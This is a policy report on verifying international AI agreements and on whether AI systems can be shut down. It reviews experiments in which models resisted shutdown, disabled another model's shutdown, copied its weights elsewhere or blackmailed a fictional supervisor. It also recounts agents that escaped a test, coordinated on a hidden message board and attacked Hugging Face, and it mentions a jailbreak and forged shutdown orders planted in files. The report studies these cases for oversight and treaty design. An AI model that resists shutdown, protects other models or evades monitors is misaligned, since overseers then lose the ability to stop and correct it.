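The temptation to cheat depends on what the rule covers. A government that lets thieves copy its companies' weights saves some money but mostly harms itself, so *G* is small and light checking might be enough. This is also largely true of shutdown capability, which a government would want for its own emergencies. Governments would be more tempted to neglect limits on harm to foreigners, and most tempted to break limits on development, because the reward could be a decisive military advantage.

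Detection also has to come early enough for other states to act. Suppose a secret project needs 12 months to build a decisive system, inspectors have a 15% chance of discovering it in any month, and other states need four months to stop it. The chance of discovery over the whole year is 86%, which would be enough to deter cheating at *G* = 4*L* if other states could still punish the winner afterwards. If they can't, only the first eight months count, and the chance of discovery falls to 1 − 0.85^8, or 73%, which is too low to deter the state from cheating.

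Shorter projects are harder to deter. Under a treaty that left the chips in place, the largest data centre could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in under an hour, so inspectors would have to spot the preparations or make the run physically impossible. Better inspection also won't deter cheating if nobody will act on its findings, because *L* is then zero and the formula requires a probability above 1, which is impossible.

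The political scientist James Fearon disputes the premise that nobody could punish a winner. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, he argues that AGI would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, because it would provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence. Even a country far ahead in AI therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. This limits what a state could gain by cheating, but does less to increase what it could lose, since few governments would believe a threat of nuclear war over an undeclared training run.

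Threats to resume racing are more believable and can sustain cooperation when countries interact repeatedly, but they stop working once AGI exists. Abraham and colleagues also count what countries gain from ordinary AI before AGI arrives. In the low-danger example, with each country committed to one pace until then, holding back must yield 0.11 more per round than racing alone if the chance of AGI arriving in a round is 10%. If the chance is 50%, it must yield 1 more. Governments are therefore harder to keep in an agreement if they expect AGI soon.

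### Inspection can reveal too much

Inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to help plan an attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this trade-off between transparency and security. One state might arm in secret, and the other might monitor it. The first state will cheat unless there is enough transparency to make detection sufficiently likely, and the amount needed rises with the speed and military value of a successful secret programme. But transparency also improves the monitoring state's prospects in a war or an arms race, and above some level that state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if the transparency needed to deter cheating is below that level.

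If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal in this model would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other side would see a breach at once and respond as fast as it would have without a treaty, so signing would leave it no worse off.

The trade-off contributed to war in Iraq. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that both protected him and hid weapons work. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

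Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could see under construction, but not aircraft or armies. Limits on aircraft or armies would have needed inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its defences were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1980s American negotiators first demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised that they could not accept the same in return. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on narrower inspections instead. The United States had found that a sensor monitoring a missile factory could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

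Other countries can see a large data centre from outside, as they can a battleship. But the same chips can serve a shop, a laboratory or an army, so the work inside is more like aircraft production, which has both civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how this overlap affects arms control. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" where inspectors could not verify limits without learning military and economic secrets. They therefore reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear inspectors learn little about a country's conventional forces from visiting a power plant, whereas AI inspectors might need to see algorithms, training data and plans for their use.

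Their objection is strongest against rules about what a model can do. A rule about the size of a training run requires less information, but Daley (2026), in the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, doubts that even this would be easy to separate from other information. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. The agreement would give warning without capping development. To check a declaration, monitors might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and utilisation, which could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing and where its bottlenecks are.

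Daley's central argument is that improving one part of AI verification can worsen another. Better analysis helps monitors find a forbidden run, but it also helps them extract secrets from harmless-looking reports. Regular totals of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the data and analyse it later with stronger AI. If the parties share less data to prevent this, they will be less sure of each other's compliance, and domestic opponents of the treaty can use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. Daley therefore wants monitoring channels that separate the compliance result from everything else and let the inspected country verify what left the site. Daley acknowledges that it is still conjecture whether this can work against a determined state.

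Engineers cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable, as a dispute from early 1963 shows. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections would have reassured the Americans, but they would also have created opportunities for spying. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate. The negotiators had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

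A neutral inspectorate could reduce the problem by reporting only whether a state had complied, a possibility Coe and Vaynman consider. This works only if both sides trust the inspectors to be impartial and to keep secrets.

### False alarms

Coe and Vaynman's model allows inspectors to miss a breach but never to accuse an honest state. Real inspectors would do both. If they carried out 500 inspections of honest sites in a year and 2% of these wrongly indicated a breach, they would produce

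$$500 \times 0.02 = 10$$

false accusations a year. Suppose there was also one real breach, which they had a 90% chance of catching. Only about one alarm in twelve would be genuine.

Such a treaty would fail if every alarm automatically led to a penalty. A country that received half the inspections would have a more than 99% chance of being falsely accused at least once in a given year, so it would expect punishment whether or not it cheated. Ignoring alarms would be just as bad, because a cheater could dismiss a true finding as another false alarm.

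Requiring a second check, by a different method, to confirm a breach would reduce false accusations. If its errors were as rare as the first check's and independent of them, false accusations would fall from ten a year to one every five years. The chance of catching a real breach would also fall, from 90% to 81%, barely above the 80% needed to deter cheating when the gain from it is four times the loss. The errors might not be independent, because a mistake in the register of chips, for example, could make both checks wrong.

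An inspection agency could respond to a first alarm by privately asking the state for an explanation. If the answer didn't settle the matter, inspectors could repeat the measurement by another method and then visit the site under agreed restrictions. The agency would take an accusation to the treaty's council only after these steps. Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it, which leaves them less to improvise in a crisis. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws a similar lesson from nuclear verification and advises against worst-case thinking. The Iraqi case also suggests that a state refusing one kind of inspection for security reasons should have another way to clear itself.

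However, seeking clarification delays action against real violations. In the example of the 12-month project, a two-month delay would cut the chance of stopping it in time from 73% to 62%. The agency could limit this loss by ordering a temporary pause at the suspected site while it investigates. An innocent owner would lose some computing time, but no state would face sanctions because of a faulty sensor.

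### The leader's reasons not to sign

The country that is ahead may have the most to lose from an agreement. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning an unrestricted race, and a treaty would let the laggard catch up until their chances were even. With the earlier prizes of 10 and 2, the leader expects 8.4 − *c* from the race and 6 from the treaty, so it should sign only if *c* exceeds 2.4. The laggard expects 3.6 − *c* from the race, so it should sign however small *c* is. Daley makes the same point about monitoring alone, arguing that if a large lead would bring a lasting advantage, the leader has no incentive to warn its rival.

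The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China wants limits because it is behind, and that it would also cheat. The institute expects that American courts would enforce the treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own side ignored it. It also objects that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the power that AI could give a state. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes a blunter version in order to dispute it: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

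Unequal enforcement is a good reason to reject a treaty that relies on national courts, but a weaker reason to reject one with foreign inspectors, whose findings would not depend on Chinese judges. Coe and Vaynman's theory gives the sceptics some support, because inspections endanger a secretive government more than one whose affairs a free press already reports. By that reasoning, China might refuse adequate inspections, and there would probably be no treaty. That China would gain from a treaty does not show that it would break one. In the example above, the laggard has good reason to sign, and the leader may gain too.

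Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that a lead in AI is worth less than it seems, because competition in military AI has no end point and rivals soon catch up. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining its methods, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Anthropic reported that Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers and train their own models on them. Racing also pushes developers to skimp on safety. If Arbel and Tokson are right, *A* is not much larger than *B* and the danger is high, which makes the race a stag hunt.

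Their argument is weakest if AI can speed up its own development, because a small lead might then grow too quickly for a rival to catch up by copying. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much it will accelerate AI capabilities. They would extend the American lead to gain time and leverage in negotiations, while also developing the technology to verify an agreement. But a larger lead could make the weaker side less willing to pause. In the example from Roussel and colleagues, a state facing an equal rival will join a pause once it rates the harm from losing control at 1.6, but one facing a strong leader will not join until it rates that harm at 3.6.

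### What the models cannot show

Nobody has measured the payoffs in these games. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country is certain to build AGI and that both governments agree about the dangers. If instead one government believes the payoffs in the low-danger column of the first table and the other believes those in the high-danger column, the first will race whatever the other does. The second, knowing this, will race too, because it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. One sceptical government is therefore enough to prevent restraint, and nobody can calculate whether that government is wrong about AI.

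When a game has two equilibria, the model also can't predict which one the players will reach. That depends on diplomacy, past behaviour and the signals each side sends. Roussel and colleagues add that a government is not a single player. A president facing an election in two years may reject a treaty that would benefit the country over twenty years, and companies have their own interests. They expect a pause to become harder to achieve as more countries join the race, so a bargain that works in theory between the United States and China could fail once a third country can build the same systems.

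## Experiments: do AI models allow themselves to be shut down?

A government can promise that humans will be able to shut down the AI systems on its territory, but keeping that promise depends partly on how the systems behave. An AI agent can run commands on a computer, and some of them may affect the mechanism for shutting it down. Shutdown resistance is any behaviour by a model that prevents or delays its own shutdown, whatever the cause.

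Theorists predicted that AI systems would resist shutdown long before anyone observed it. A system that is off cannot finish its task, so staying on helps with almost any goal. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want, so the prediction needs further assumptions about what an agent's goals are and how it weighs them. Since 2025 researchers have been able to test the prediction on real models.

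### The maths experiment

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports the largest early experiment. The three researchers, who work at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. In each trial, a model worked through simple maths problems on an isolated computer, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a notice warned that the next use of the command would shut the computer down. The model could then accept the shutdown and leave the task unfinished, or interfere. A trial counted as resistance if the model managed to keep answering problems.

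According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 (all from 2025), resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction to allow it. When the user's message told them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when a clearer instruction said to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task. The rate fell to 2% when Grok 4 was told that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

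Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application's developer can give a model before any user writes to it. OpenAI, however, trains its models to prioritize the system prompt over users' messages. The highest rate of shutdown resistance they recorded despite an explicit instruction was 97% (95% confidence interval: 96% to 98%). Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* attributes that figure to Grok 4, whose rate rose from 93% to 97% after the researchers made the instruction stricter.

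Grok 4's rate is therefore 2% in one account and 97% in another, although both seem to use the same strict wording. The most likely explanation is that the instruction was in the user's message in one case and in the system prompt in the other. A regulator would learn very little from either number without the exact prompt.

### The dispute over the cause

A team at Google DeepMind replied in 2025 that the models were confused about what the user wanted, because the user had asked them both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop them finishing. The team told three leading models that shutdown took priority and that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. Thorstad reports that resistance then disappeared completely. It didn't return when the team told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, although a drive to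 survive ought to cause resistance in that case. The models also always complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the task.

A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated both experiments on OpenAI's o4-mini around the end of 2025. With Palisade's instruction in the system prompt, the model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in the original study. The difference is borderline statistically significant. With DeepMind's wording, the model resisted in none of 100 runs.

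Palisade's researchers accept that ambiguity plays a part but told critics that it "can't be the whole explanation", according to Live Science. They think the most likely cause is reinforcement learning, which may have taught some models to prioritize finishing tasks over carefully following instructions. They also argue that models in real use will often face conflicting instructions, as Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports.

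DeepMind's result is strong evidence against a survival drive in this experiment, because a very strong drive would not vanish when the instructions were made clearer. It is much weaker evidence that the behaviour is harmless. Few operators will write instructions as careful as DeepMind's, and even those who do may not foresee which conflict will arise. o4-mini also resisted shutdown after reading "allow yourself to be shut down, even if you have not completed the task", which isn't very ambiguous.

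Thorstad also objects that the trials involved no serious harm, that they used a single task, and that one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance. The first objection is fair, since a model that resists shutdown during a maths quiz may behave differently if carrying on would hurt people. Newer experiments have largely answered the second. The third holds when the instruction is in the user's message, but when it was in the system prompt, o4-mini resisted as well as Grok 4.

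### Models that protect other models

Companies increasingly use one AI agent to supervise another, so shutting down one model may depend on another. Computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz examined this in a working paper, which Fortune (2026) covered in April. They placed seven models in a fictional company and asked each to assess another model's work or manage the files that held its weights. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown, and nobody asked the models to prevent it.

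*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that all seven models acted to protect another model at significant rates. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro moved another model's weights to a different server in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly and argued that the shutdown was unethical. The models also protected partners that had cooperated poorly, though less often. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average when it knew of another model, compared with 1% when it did not.

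These rates come from stories that the researchers wrote to provoke the behaviour. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) classes the study as a stress test and rates its realism as medium, and that of the maths experiment lower still. In March 2026 Google DeepMind published evidence that earlier cases of scheming against shutdown depended largely on prompts that stressed the importance of the goal. Without such language, which business users almost never include, the behaviour fell to almost nothing. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley work, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently moved weights when it ran in software that companies use to build agents, although the company and the threatened colleague were still invented.

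Song's team doesn't know why the models behaved this way. Its paper lists role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm and a real motive to preserve other models as possible causes. Copying the weights elsewhere is the important result for a treaty because it could defeat a shutdown even if the original copy stopped on command.

### Tests closer to ordinary work

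In May 2026, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to test models in less dramatic scenarios. They gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within budget or finishing an analysis before a machine shut down. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, and some of the shortcuts involved tampering with shutdown controls. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in 168 runs each.

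About a fifth of the cases behind the 5.1% figure came from the two test conditions, out of eight, that permitted the shortcut, so the figure is not a rate of disobedience. Comparing the conditions is more informative. When the official procedure was open and the shortcut forbidden, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the number rose to 37. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. Agents therefore seem more likely to break a rule when they have no permitted way to finish a task than when they are told it is critical, and a shutdown order in the middle of a task leaves them no permitted way to finish.

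The best evidence on newer models comes from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026). *ShutdownMod* inserted an order to stop into recordings of AI agents at work, then asked a model to respond as if it were the agent. It used 50 recordings from each of three collections: software fixes, tasks on a computer's command line, and real developers' sessions with a coding assistant. The six kinds of order ranged from a plain request to stop to a notice that the machine was needed for an emergency. Seven models were tested with each kind of order at ten points in each recording, for 63,000 tests in total.

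Attackers hide instructions in the text that agents read, so a model has good reason to distrust a sudden order. Biyani and colleagues therefore let the models check each order's digital signature, which proves that the order came from the authorised operator. They also ran a smaller experiment without signatures, and another in which they planted forged orders in files the models had to read. The first four columns below give the share of orders that each model did not obey. The last column gives the share of forged orders that it wrongly obeyed.

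| Model | Software fixes | Command line | Real sessions | Command line, no signatures | Forged orders obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
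| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

With signatures, four of the seven models disobeyed at most 1.1% of orders in any collection. Grok 4.6 disobeyed at most 0.4%. Its low rate doesn't prove that xAI fixed the problem seen in Grok 4, because Palisade counted successful interference with a shutdown mechanism, whereas Biyani and colleagues counted any failure to stop, including a request for more time. In most failures on the software and command-line tasks, the model simply issued its next command, so a monitor that looked only for open refusals would have missed these failures.

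Signatures helped most models but did not always prevent failures. In 61% of the failures in real sessions, the model had already checked the order and the check had shown it was genuine. Without signatures, there was a trade-off between obeying genuine orders and ignoring forged ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for nearly anyone, while Fable 5 ignored almost all forgeries but also 23% of genuine orders on the command line.

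The experiment has limits that matter for a treaty. The researchers blocked the models' commands, so they recorded whether a model decided to stop, not whether a program actually stopped. A model that discouraged its operator from ever giving the order to stop would have scored perfectly. All the tasks involved software, and all the goals came from the recordings. Biyani and colleagues warn that a model that acquired harmful goals in training might resist shutdown more.

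Developers' own reports provide less evidence. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude 4 became notorious for an experiment in which the model blackmailed a fictional supervisor who planned to shut it down. The experiment showed that this behaviour can occur but did not measure how common it is. The opening summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives no figure for shutdown behaviour, but it reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI later added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

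### Why the cause matters more to engineers than to inspectors

A developer needs to know why a model didn't stop in order to fix it. If the model was confused, the developer can write clearer instructions and digitally sign shutdown orders. If training taught it to finish tasks above all else, the developer must change what training rewards, because new wording will fix one situation but not the next. A model that valued its own survival would be even harder to fix, since it might follow clear instructions only when little was at stake.

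The models' explanations give some clues. On the command-line tasks, models complained that the order looked suspicious in 39% of failures and said that the task came first in 22%. On the software fixes, they gave no explanation in about half of failures. Biyani and colleagues also point out that a stated reason may differ from the real cause. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions, so that conflicting instructions can't explain the result.

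A treaty could require an AI system to stop within a set time of an authorised order, even if no one yet knows why a system might fail to do so. Similarly, a lift inspector who finds that the emergency stop fails once in fifty attempts can close the lift without knowing which part is faulty. If an AI system didn't stop in time, its developer would have to find out why.

However, the reason a model resists shutdown affects how far anyone should trust a passed test. If the only problem is confusion, a model that obeys clear orders in a test should obey equally clear orders in use. But a model that has acquired goals of its own may behave well in a test it recognises and still resist shutdown in use. An agency could write its rule without settling the dispute, but it would still need researchers to investigate the cause.

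### A shutdown test that an agency could require

An inspection agency could use a test based on these experiments to fill the gap on shutdown in the draft treaties. It would test the model with the software and instructions the company actually uses, because small changes to either can change the result. The agency would choose the tasks and keep them secret. It would record whether the program actually stopped, not only whether the model's output indicated that it would.

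| Condition | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Signed order, early, midway and late in a task | Some models carried on after confirming the signature |
| Forged order | Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 |
| Order that conflicts with the system prompt | Moving one instruction changed compliance |
| Order that leaves no permitted way to finish | Blocking the official procedure raised rule-breaking from 4 to 37 runs in 210 |
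| Order to stop another model | Gemini 3 Flash prevented this in 99.7% of trials |
| Shutdown controls within the model's reach | A model may act before any order arrives |

The list leaves out genuine unsigned orders. A model can't tell these from good forgeries, so the agency should require every operator to have a signed channel and then test whether the model respects it.

The number of trials determines how much a clean result proves. Suppose a model fails a fraction *p* of the time and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

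$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The BlueDot participant's zero failures in 100 runs therefore show only that o4-mini's failure rate under DeepMind's wording was probably below 3%. A tester needs 300 trials without a failure to show a rate below 1%, and 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1%.

Trials on the same task are not fully independent, because a model that ignores an order at one point in a job may well ignore it at the next. Fable 5 had no failures in 3,000 tests on real developers' sessions, which would put its failure rate below 0.1% if the tests were independent. But they came from only 50 sessions. In the extreme case where all the tests on one session succeed or fail together, the effective sample is 50 and the upper bound is 6%. Biyani and colleagues allowed for this by treating each task as a unit when they calculated their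 margins of error. An agency could avoid most of the problem by using a different task for every trial within a condition.

A pass mark of zero failures would also reject some good models. A model that fails once in 10,000 orders has a tenth of the failure rate that a 0.1% standard allows, but it would have about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. Allowing up to two failures in 6,300 trials gives the same 0.1% bound and would pass that model about 97% of the time. Testing six conditions this way would take about 38,000 trials, well below the 63,000 that six researchers ran for *ShutdownMod*. The agency could therefore repeat the test whenever a company substantially changed its model.

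All these bounds apply only to situations like those in the test, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Using real sessions makes a test harder to recognise. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 0.95 or higher for the software and command-line tests but 0.79 for the tests using real sessions, about the same as the 0.81 for transcripts of genuine use. More capable models may be better at distinguishing tests from genuine use, so the agency would have to keep replacing its recordings.

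A strict standard could also make models less useful. Thorstad argues that the technical methods proposed so far to make agents accept shutdown greatly reduce performance, and doubts that the present evidence justifies this loss. That criticism applies to particular ways of building agents. A standard that tests results would let developers look for methods that reduce performance less, and the low failure rates of several current models suggest that a demanding standard for ordinary coding work may already be achievable. Nobody has shown the same for harder conditions, such as stopping another model.

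The acceptable failure rate depends on how many copies of a model are running. If a company runs 100,000 copies of a model that just meets the 0.1% standard, about 100 of them could ignore an order to stop. Repeating the order would stop those that failed by chance, but perhaps not those whose situation led them to resist. To stop those, the operator would need a way to switch off the hardware without the model's cooperation.

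## Case studies: can governments and companies switch a system off?

Switching off the hardware is only one step in stopping an AI system. Someone must first notice the problem, find the machines the system runs on and get the authority to act. The operator then has to stop the system from answering requests, shut down the machines if that fails, and prevent a restart. Meanwhile, hospitals, banks and other customers may need a replacement.

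*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), lists the possible responses in escalating order, from monitoring to cutting a data centre off from the electricity grid. The last column of the table draws largely on the study's reasons why a response might fail.

| Step | Who can do it | How fast | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Developer, the firm using the system, or a victim | The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face ran for two and a half days | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely |
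| Find the machines | Developer or cloud company | Fast for the developer's own servers | Copies run under accounts nobody knows about |
| Obtain authority | The company, a government department or a court | At once for a willing company | Officials can't agree that control has been lost |
| Stop requests | Developer | Under seven hours in June 2026 | The developer doesn't control the copies |
| Stop the machines | Data-centre operator, or a utility | No fast lawful route in the US if the operator refuses | Backup power |
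| Prevent a restart | Operators and cloud companies | For as long as the danger lasts | One missed password or network path |
| Keep services running | Developer and customers | At once, if an older model is ready | Nobody prepared a replacement |

### Noticing the problem and finding the machines

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, they compromised its production systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. That activity may have been part of a different episode, so the six-day gap is not a reliable measure of how long OpenAI took to notice the attack. But the attack lasted long enough that people could have stopped it by hand if they had known about it.

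The number of agents made the attack harder to spot, because a monitor that checked each agent on its own could easily have missed a plan spread across hundreds. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* reports that an independent investigation found roughly 1,200 agents, meant to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then joined the attack.

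OpenAI has since overhauled its response system and is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An AI monitor reads the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. Automatic shutdown would not have to wait for a person to read an alert and decide what to do, but it would help only where the reasoning reveals the problem and OpenAI controls the computers.

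How much an automatic alarm should shut down depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 100,000, or ten a day. Stopping only those ten sessions would be a nuisance, but shutting down the whole service each time would make it unusable. The automatic response should therefore begin by stopping the flagged agent and revoking its access rights, and extend to other agents only if there is evidence that they are involved.

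The machines are easy to find when a company runs its own model on its own servers. Colgan and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments that it calls consulting fees. It creates new access rights for itself under the firm's billing account and feeds the firm false logs. The firm sees nothing wrong, and the original developer has no control over the adapted agent. The sites that could host such an agent are also smaller, more numerous and less visible than the data centres used for training.

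### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a leading model. Anthropic had released two versions of it on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small number of trusted cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June to suspend access by any foreign national. The order was based on national security export controls, which the Commerce Department administers. Fortune reported that the controls also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

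Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off Fable 5 for everyone and left its other models online. It announced the shutdown the same evening, less than seven hours after the order arrived. It described Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The reason for the order was a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic produced this evidence in its own defence, but researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extremely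 strong. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

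The case is good evidence that a government can stop a company from serving a model within hours, even when the company disagrees. It is poor evidence for the harder steps, because Anthropic obeyed, knew where its servers were, and had a model that was not trying to stay on. The order concerned who could use the model, so it did not require Anthropic to turn off any chips.

The shutdown was so broad partly by accident, because Anthropic had no nationality check. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and suggests that AI companies consider checking nationality. If they did, the same order would cut off only foreign customers, which would not help in an emergency caused by the model itself, because the model would still be running for Americans.

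### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues treat cutting a system's electricity as the last step, to be taken if the developer, the data-centre operator and the network companies all fail to stop it, because it is the least precise and most costly response. They also conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could cut the power quickly within the law.

Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that American electricity law has no procedure for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for disconnecting a computing facility that harms people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually obtain a court order, but the AI agent could copy itself elsewhere while they waited. Colgan and colleagues still think the courts are the realistic route if private firms won't act voluntarily, and they call a grid cut-off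 a weak backstop at best.

The US federal government has emergency powers over electricity. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has used these powers, which were designed for wartime and sudden emergencies, to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. A president might try to stretch the same powers to disconnect a data centre, but officials would be improvising and the data centre's owner could sue.

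Colgan and colleagues identify five failure modes that could undermine a shutdown order, including the difficulty of locating the agent, backup power, and uncertainty about which laws and institutions apply. In two recent events, on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The US government relied on this backup power during a heatwave in July 2026, when the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on their generators so that residents could use more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

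Some new data centres have their own power plants as well as backup generators. Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. xAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, draws power from dozens of turbines about a mile away in Mississippi, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. To cut its power, officials would have to disconnect it from the grid and stop the turbines or their gas supply, which would require authority in two states. Ordering the operator to shut down the chips would be simpler if the operator cooperated.

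Cooperation could fail in four ways, according to Colgan and colleagues. The developer might be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. It might be unable to act. The system might have turned the developer's own monitoring and passwords against it. Or people might not agree quickly enough that the system was out of control. If each failure had an independent one-in-ten chance, all four would happen together in one of every 10,000 emergencies. But a capable agent could cause all of them by deceiving or threatening the people in charge, so the failures may not be independent and the real risk could be much higher.

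The study's conclusion is narrower than the claim that nobody could pull the plug. It concerns American law and a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. In a threat to civilisation, Colgan and colleagues accept, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. They also assume that the agent cannot re-establish itself faster than people can respond. Shutdown works only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{locate}} + t_{\text{authorise}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{copy}}$$

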